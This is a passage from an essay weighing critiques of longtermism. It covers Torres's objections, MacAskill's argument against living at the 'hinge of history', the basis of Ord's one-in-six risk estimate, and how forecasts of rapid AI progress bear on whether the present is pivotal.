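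After MacAskill's book came out, Torres (2022) complained in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* that this literature leaves readers with "a rosy picture of the climate crisis". A reader replied beneath the article by quoting the sources Torres had cited. In one of them, on the Effective Altruism Forum, John Halstead says that engineered viruses, AI and nuclear war are more pressing than climate change "on the margin" because they are so neglected. But his picture isn't rosy, since he also calls climate change one of the world's most important problems.

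Torres had a stronger case against MacAskill's claim that farming would still be possible in most regions after 15 degrees of warming. MacAskill reasoned that the heat would stay below the limit that kills crops. Another commenter beneath the article pointed out that this limit is around 45°C, but that even crops that survive can lose nearly their whole yield at 30 to 34°C if the heat comes when they flower.

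The argument about margins doesn't answer Torres's objection in principle. Torres tentatively agrees that climate change is unlikely to be an existential risk as longtermists define the term, but faults the definition. It puts a nuclear war in which nine billion people starve in the same category as a future in which people live well with today's technology for 800 million years and then die out. And in the calculation that equates climate change with the loss of 100 billion lives, almost all of the total comes from the small chance that civilisation never recovers. The 18 million Bangladeshis whom rising seas and storms may displace by 2050 add almost nothing to it, though most people who want action on climate change want it largely for the sake of people like these.

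### Does longtermism defeat itself?

In the remaining argument, Torres grants the longtermists their goal but questions how they pursue it. On Bostrom's account, humanity can fulfil its potential only with very advanced technology, which would let people settle space and create digital minds. But longtermists agree that nearly all existential risk now comes from technology. Torres writes that the chance of extinction within a century was negligible two centuries ago, is now perhaps 15 to 25 percent, and will almost certainly keep growing. If so, trying to fulfil this potential is the most likely way to lose it, and safety may require people to slow or abandon the most dangerous technologies.

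Balwit agreed with Torres about where the danger lies, but answered that longtermists can't stop technological progress by themselves, and that a general pause or reversal was "deeply implausible" short of a disaster. She said they aim instead to have protective technologies, such as better vaccines, arrive before dangerous ones. She thought many longtermists would probably slow technology down if they could. Belfield also assumed that stopping progress was hard or impossible, but allowed that one might reasonably question this.

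By longtermists' own figures, delay uses up very little of humanity's future. If humanity could last a billion years, a century is one ten-millionth of that time, so waiting a century is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in ten million. Longtermism therefore strongly supports slowing a dangerous technology whenever slowing it would work. Torres's argument still counts against longtermists who want progress to continue at full speed, or who fear a pause more than the technology. MacAskill is a partial example, since The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* reports that he finds the prospect of technological stagnation terrifying.

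Balwit's doubts about feasibility look weaker five years later, at least for AI. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would let the government block risky training and would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. People can support such measures without holding any view about the far future.

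But Amodei opposes a general pause, and Congress has not passed a law of this kind, so Balwit may still be right that a complete halt is out of reach. Torres also has in mind something more lasting than a 90-day wait. They describe a world in which people give up dangerous new technology for good and live contentedly in small green communities, where everyone owns a kitten and watches the sunsets. That world would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but Belfield reads Ord's definition as allowing that it could be a perfectly good use of humanity's potential, if people had thought it over first.

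## Is the belief self-important, and is it false?

A flattering belief can be true. Doctors in an epidemic who think their work matters more than usual are probably right, and some of them probably enjoy thinking it. If longtermists like the idea that they live at the hinge of history, that is a reason to check their arguments more carefully, because people tend to go easy on conclusions they like, but it isn't evidence against the idea. Some longtermists have raised the worry themselves. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast with Ord as the guest, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) listed among their topics whether this is the most important time in history or whether that is "a narcissistic delusion".

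### Where one in six comes from

Torres's most direct claim about a longtermist's motives concerns Ord's one-in-six estimate. In the September 2022 Salon essay, Torres wrote that Ord had basically "pulled it out of a hat", and suggested that he might have picked one in six because people remember it, since it is the chance of dying in Russian roulette. Torres added that a tiny number would have made it hard to raise money, and a number like 90 percent would have made people give up. Torres contrasts Ord with the futurist Bruce Tonn, who put the chance of human extinction at "maybe one chance in tens of millions to tens of billions".

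Torres gives no direct evidence of what Ord intended. The essay quotes several effective altruists on how to market their movement, but Torres infers Ord's motive from how useful the number would be, and marks the inference with "it seems to me". The inference is weak because many other numbers would have been useful too. One in twenty or one in three would also have alarmed governments without causing despair.

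Ord in fact told Wiblin and colleagues that he put the risk at one in three if humanity mostly went on ignoring it, and that perhaps this should be the headline figure. He made the comparison with Russian roulette himself, saying that there were something like two bullets in the gun and that people would probably remove one. He described all these numbers as subjective estimates, which he had kept separate from the scientific ones. He included them because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book calling a risk "serious" without saying whether he meant one in a million or something far higher.

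Ord's total of 1 in 6 is the sum of separate risks. He gives 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, with most of the rest coming from other or unforeseen dangers. He gets the AI figure by multiplying a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20 percent chance that they then lose control of their future. So about 60 percent of the total depends on two guesses. If the 20 percent were 5 percent, the total would fall to about 1 in 11.

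Torres is therefore right that no data set produces the number, but Ord never claimed that one did. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the book's warning that the numbers are not "completely objective" and are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. Ord later judged the risk from climate change to be lower, partly because climate scientists had become more confident that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would not cause extreme warming.

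The contrast with Tonn is also less damaging than it looks. Tonn was estimating the risk of extinction, while Ord's figure also covers disasters that people survive but never recover from. In the passage Torres quotes, Tonn's reason is that people are good at adapting and surviving, which is no more rigorous than Ord's reasoning. Even with a low estimate, the subject would still have mattered to Tonn, who argues in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (2009) that the highest acceptable risk is about 10^-20. If the two figures cover similar periods, even the lowest risk in the range Torres quotes is more than a billion times that limit.

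MacAskill makes a better case for suspicion without accusing anyone of dishonesty. He says that people who want the world to do more about extinction, himself included, would be pleased if others thought the risk was high, even if it were low, so they may exaggerate it without noticing. He adds that people find it much easier to see the importance of what is happening around them than of events in the distant past or future. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

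In *Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2022) comes closer than Torres to saying that people hold the belief because it appeals to them. He finds something "romantically attractive" in the idea that the next century or two are uniquely crucial, and worries that thinking about billions of years could distract people, especially those "prone to grandiose fantasies", from the people around them. He says he doesn't accuse Ord of this. The same suspicion should extend to Torres, who also believes that today's danger is unprecedented.

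### MacAskill's case against the hinge

MacAskill has more reason than most people to want the hinge claim to be true, but he concludes that it is "quite unlikely to be true". His main argument starts from how improbable the claim is before considering the evidence. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in Scotland, the chance that she is one of Scotland's hundred funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million. MacAskill thinks we should likewise treat ourselves as random members of the whole human population, past and future.

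If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and a billion people live in each century, that population will be 10^16. If people also settle 0.1 percent of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, with as many people at each, it will be 10^24. The chance of being among the million most influential is then 10^6 ÷ 10^24, or 10^-18, which is about the chance of dealing a royal flush three times in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

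Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability, but MacAskill doubts that longtermists have evidence that strong. To raise the probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten, they would need evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a ratio of about three. MacAskill wrote that the arguments for the hinge were informal arguments about the future that few outside critics had examined closely.

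He also calls the claim "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but if the cards come out in perfect sequence, the natural conclusion is that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, someone who concludes that they are among the most important people who will ever live should suspect their reasoning. This is the most reasonable version of the self-importance charge because it gives a reason to doubt the belief, rather than only a reason to dislike the people who hold it.

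Ord disagreed about the starting point when MacAskill posted an early version online. He argued that early centuries deserve a higher probability than later ones, because extinction or a permanent lock-in of values can happen only once, and if it happens early, no later century can be decisive. He used a standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* periods without it, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so this century's chance is roughly 1 in 2,000. But about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so counting lives instead of centuries raises the chance to around 5 percent.

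MacAskill replies that this method would have predicted that the most influential people had already lived, and that nobody would use it to find the funniest or most beautiful person in history. Ord seems right about one-off events such as extinction, and MacAskill about ordinary superlatives. Being among the most influential people ever is a superlative that depends heavily on when a one-off event occurs, so each argument partly applies. A reader who is unsure which method to use should end up with a probability far above 10^-18, even if they think there is only a small chance that Ord is right.

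None of this implies that the present is safe. *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people living at a time of high extinction risk could still have little influence, because the risk might stay high for many centuries or they might be unable to reduce it. So someone could accept both MacAskill's argument and Ord's one-in-six estimate.

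### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen points out that MacAskill's definition of the hinge has an odd result because it assumes that humanity survives. If we knew that we lived at the hinge, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

Mogensen suggests repairing the argument by assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, but this greatly weakens it. There might, for example, be a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is a million in 7.7 billion, or 1 in 7,700. Multiplying this by 10 percent gives about 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's 10^-18.

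That probability is still small, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that humanity dies out soon. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,500, far above the 100 that statisticians conventionally call decisive. Mogensen shows that MacAskill hasn't refuted Parfit, but doesn't claim to show that Parfit was right. He concludes that both sides first need to be clearer about what they mean.

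### Are the most influential people yet to be born?

MacAskill also argues, regardless of the size of the future population, that people have become more influential over time, mainly because they know more. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, that piles of straw produced mice, and that women and people of other religions mattered less than Christian men. We would have wanted that person to save their money for us. MacAskill makes a similar though weaker case about people in 1920 and 1970, who knew much less about nuclear winter, climate change and AI. Since knowledge is likely to keep growing, we should expect our successors to be more influential than we are.

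Mogensen sees a tension between MacAskill's advice to distrust any argument that makes us exceptional and his claim that we are more influential than any of the hundred billion or so people who came before us. Mogensen also thinks the trend doesn't settle whether a donor should spend now or invest, because the value of investing may have risen too. If the values of spending and investing had always risen together, the trend would give no reason to wait.

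The argument from knowledge is a convincing warning against confidence but a less convincing reason to wait, because our successors will use their better knowledge only if they exist and are still free to choose. In 1600 nobody could have destroyed humanity or fixed its values forever, so leaving decisions to later generations was fairly safe. If people can do either this century, leaving decisions to later generations is risky.

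MacAskill grants two considerations in favour of the present being pivotal. One is that everyone lives on a single planet. A single disaster could therefore reach us all, and anyone can talk to almost anyone else immediately, whereas a message could take 100,000 years to cross a civilisation spread across the galaxy. A given sum of money is also a larger share of the total than it would be in such a civilisation. But MacAskill thinks that leaving Earth would do little to reduce the risk from a hostile superintelligence, and that people may remain on one planet for thousands of years.

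The other, which he considers the strongest argument for the hinge, is the speed of economic and technological change. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow, so a period of growth like ours is rare. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical inventions, one is more likely to appear while technology is changing fast.

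MacAskill concludes from these considerations that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, although he rejects the narrower claim that they are alive today. His conclusion is still remarkable, because civilisation could last billions of years.

### Will the danger ever pass?

Schwitzgebel disputes the other half of the "time of perils" idea, that the risk will fall and stay low. Ord expects humanity's wisdom to catch up with its power, but Schwitzgebel finds little argument for this. He thinks later centuries will probably be more dangerous than ours, because better technology lets more people cause more destruction. Even if most people became very cautious, selfish groups could profit from a technology with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of destroying humanity, and could flourish for a long time before it did. At a risk of 1 percent per century,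 humanity has almost no chance of lasting a million years.

If Schwitzgebel is right, our century is about as crucial as the next few. The philosopher David Thorstad worked out how this affects the longtermist calculation in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). Suppose the risk of extinction is one in six in every century. Humanity will then survive five more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk completely raises the average to six. If the risk is one in a hundred, the average rises from 99 to 100, which is also a gain of one century. Someone who thinks the risk is high now can therefore claim an astronomical value for preventing extinction this century only if they also think the risk will be low later.

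A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post replied that a small chance of lasting safety would be enough, since a 1 percent chance of surviving for ten million centuries is worth 100,000 centuries in expectation. Schwitzgebel granted that 1 percent might be reasonable if people spread so far among the stars that no single disaster could reach them all. He also granted that his argument may not work without his others, such as our ignorance about what would benefit the distant future. The longtermist calculation then still works, but the enormous value of acting now would depend on an outcome that is 99 percent likely not to happen, which is close to the reliance on small probabilities that Torres objected to.

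Schwitzgebel still wants governments to treat extinction as a major concern. He thinks the interests of our children and grandchildren are reason enough to avoid a nuclear war.

### Is Torres a longtermist?

That position sounds like Torres's, and Avital Balwit used the resemblance in her 2021 reply to argue that Torres is a longtermist, even if Torres prefers another name for the view. Torres thinks extinction would be very bad, believes the present is unusually dangerous, and tells readers to care about the long term.

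Balwit has a good case if longtermism means only that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Torres thinks this mild definition hides the view's real content, and would have preferred the name "potentialism", because longtermists ultimately want to fulfil humanity's supposed potential in the cosmos. For Balwit, that potential means first of all the people who could exist, but Torres denies that it would be a loss if those people never existed.

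The disagreement changes what it means to call the present pivotal. Suppose Torres and a longtermist agree on a one-in-six chance of extinction this century. Torres mainly counts the suffering and deaths of the people alive when it happens, which is already an excellent reason to prevent it, while the longtermist also counts everyone who would have lived afterwards. Torres can therefore believe that this is the most dangerous time in history without believing that trillions of lives depend on it. Balwit is right that Torres shares longtermists' concern about the future, but Torres rejects strong longtermism's distinctive premise.

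### The case from AI

Large numbers support the hinge claim less than they seem to, because a bigger future makes the hinge more important but also less likely to be now. If *N* people are still to come, then on MacAskill's method the chance of being among the million most influential is about a million divided by *N*. If those million people affect everyone who comes after them, about *N* lives are at stake. *N* cancels out when the two are multiplied, so only specific evidence about the present can settle the matter.

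Most of that evidence now concerns AI. MacAskill's argument from rapid growth and Karnofsky's timeline of the galaxy both picked out a period of centuries or millennia. Narrowing that period to our lifetimes requires a forecast about AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled dictatorships, the ownership of resources in space and the moral status of digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people can't always leave these problems to later AI systems and should start preparing now.

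If they are right about the pace, the case for patient saving becomes much weaker. A fund that grows 17,000-fold over 200 years is of little use if the main decisions come within 20 years. The evidence has also improved since MacAskill complained that the case for a pivotal present consisted of informal arguments, because researchers can now measure how much of their own work AI does.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in AI's abilities. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable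 answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, the important decisions will probably be spread over a longer period, and people will have more chances to correct mistakes. The present could still matter a great deal, though no single decade would have to be decisive. They urge institutional reform now and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The disagreement is about how fast laboratories, companies and governments can change, and neither side needs an estimate of how many people will live in the galaxy. The next ten or twenty years should also provide much better evidence about who is right, which they could not do for a claim about the next billion years.

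A very fast transition would make our time more decisive, but not necessarily more influential. In his paper on the hinge of history, MacAskill pointed out that rapid change makes it much harder, or even impossible, to plan reliably for the long term, because nobody can predict which technologies will come next. If a century of progress arrives in a few years, the people living through it may have less control over the result than if it took a hundred.
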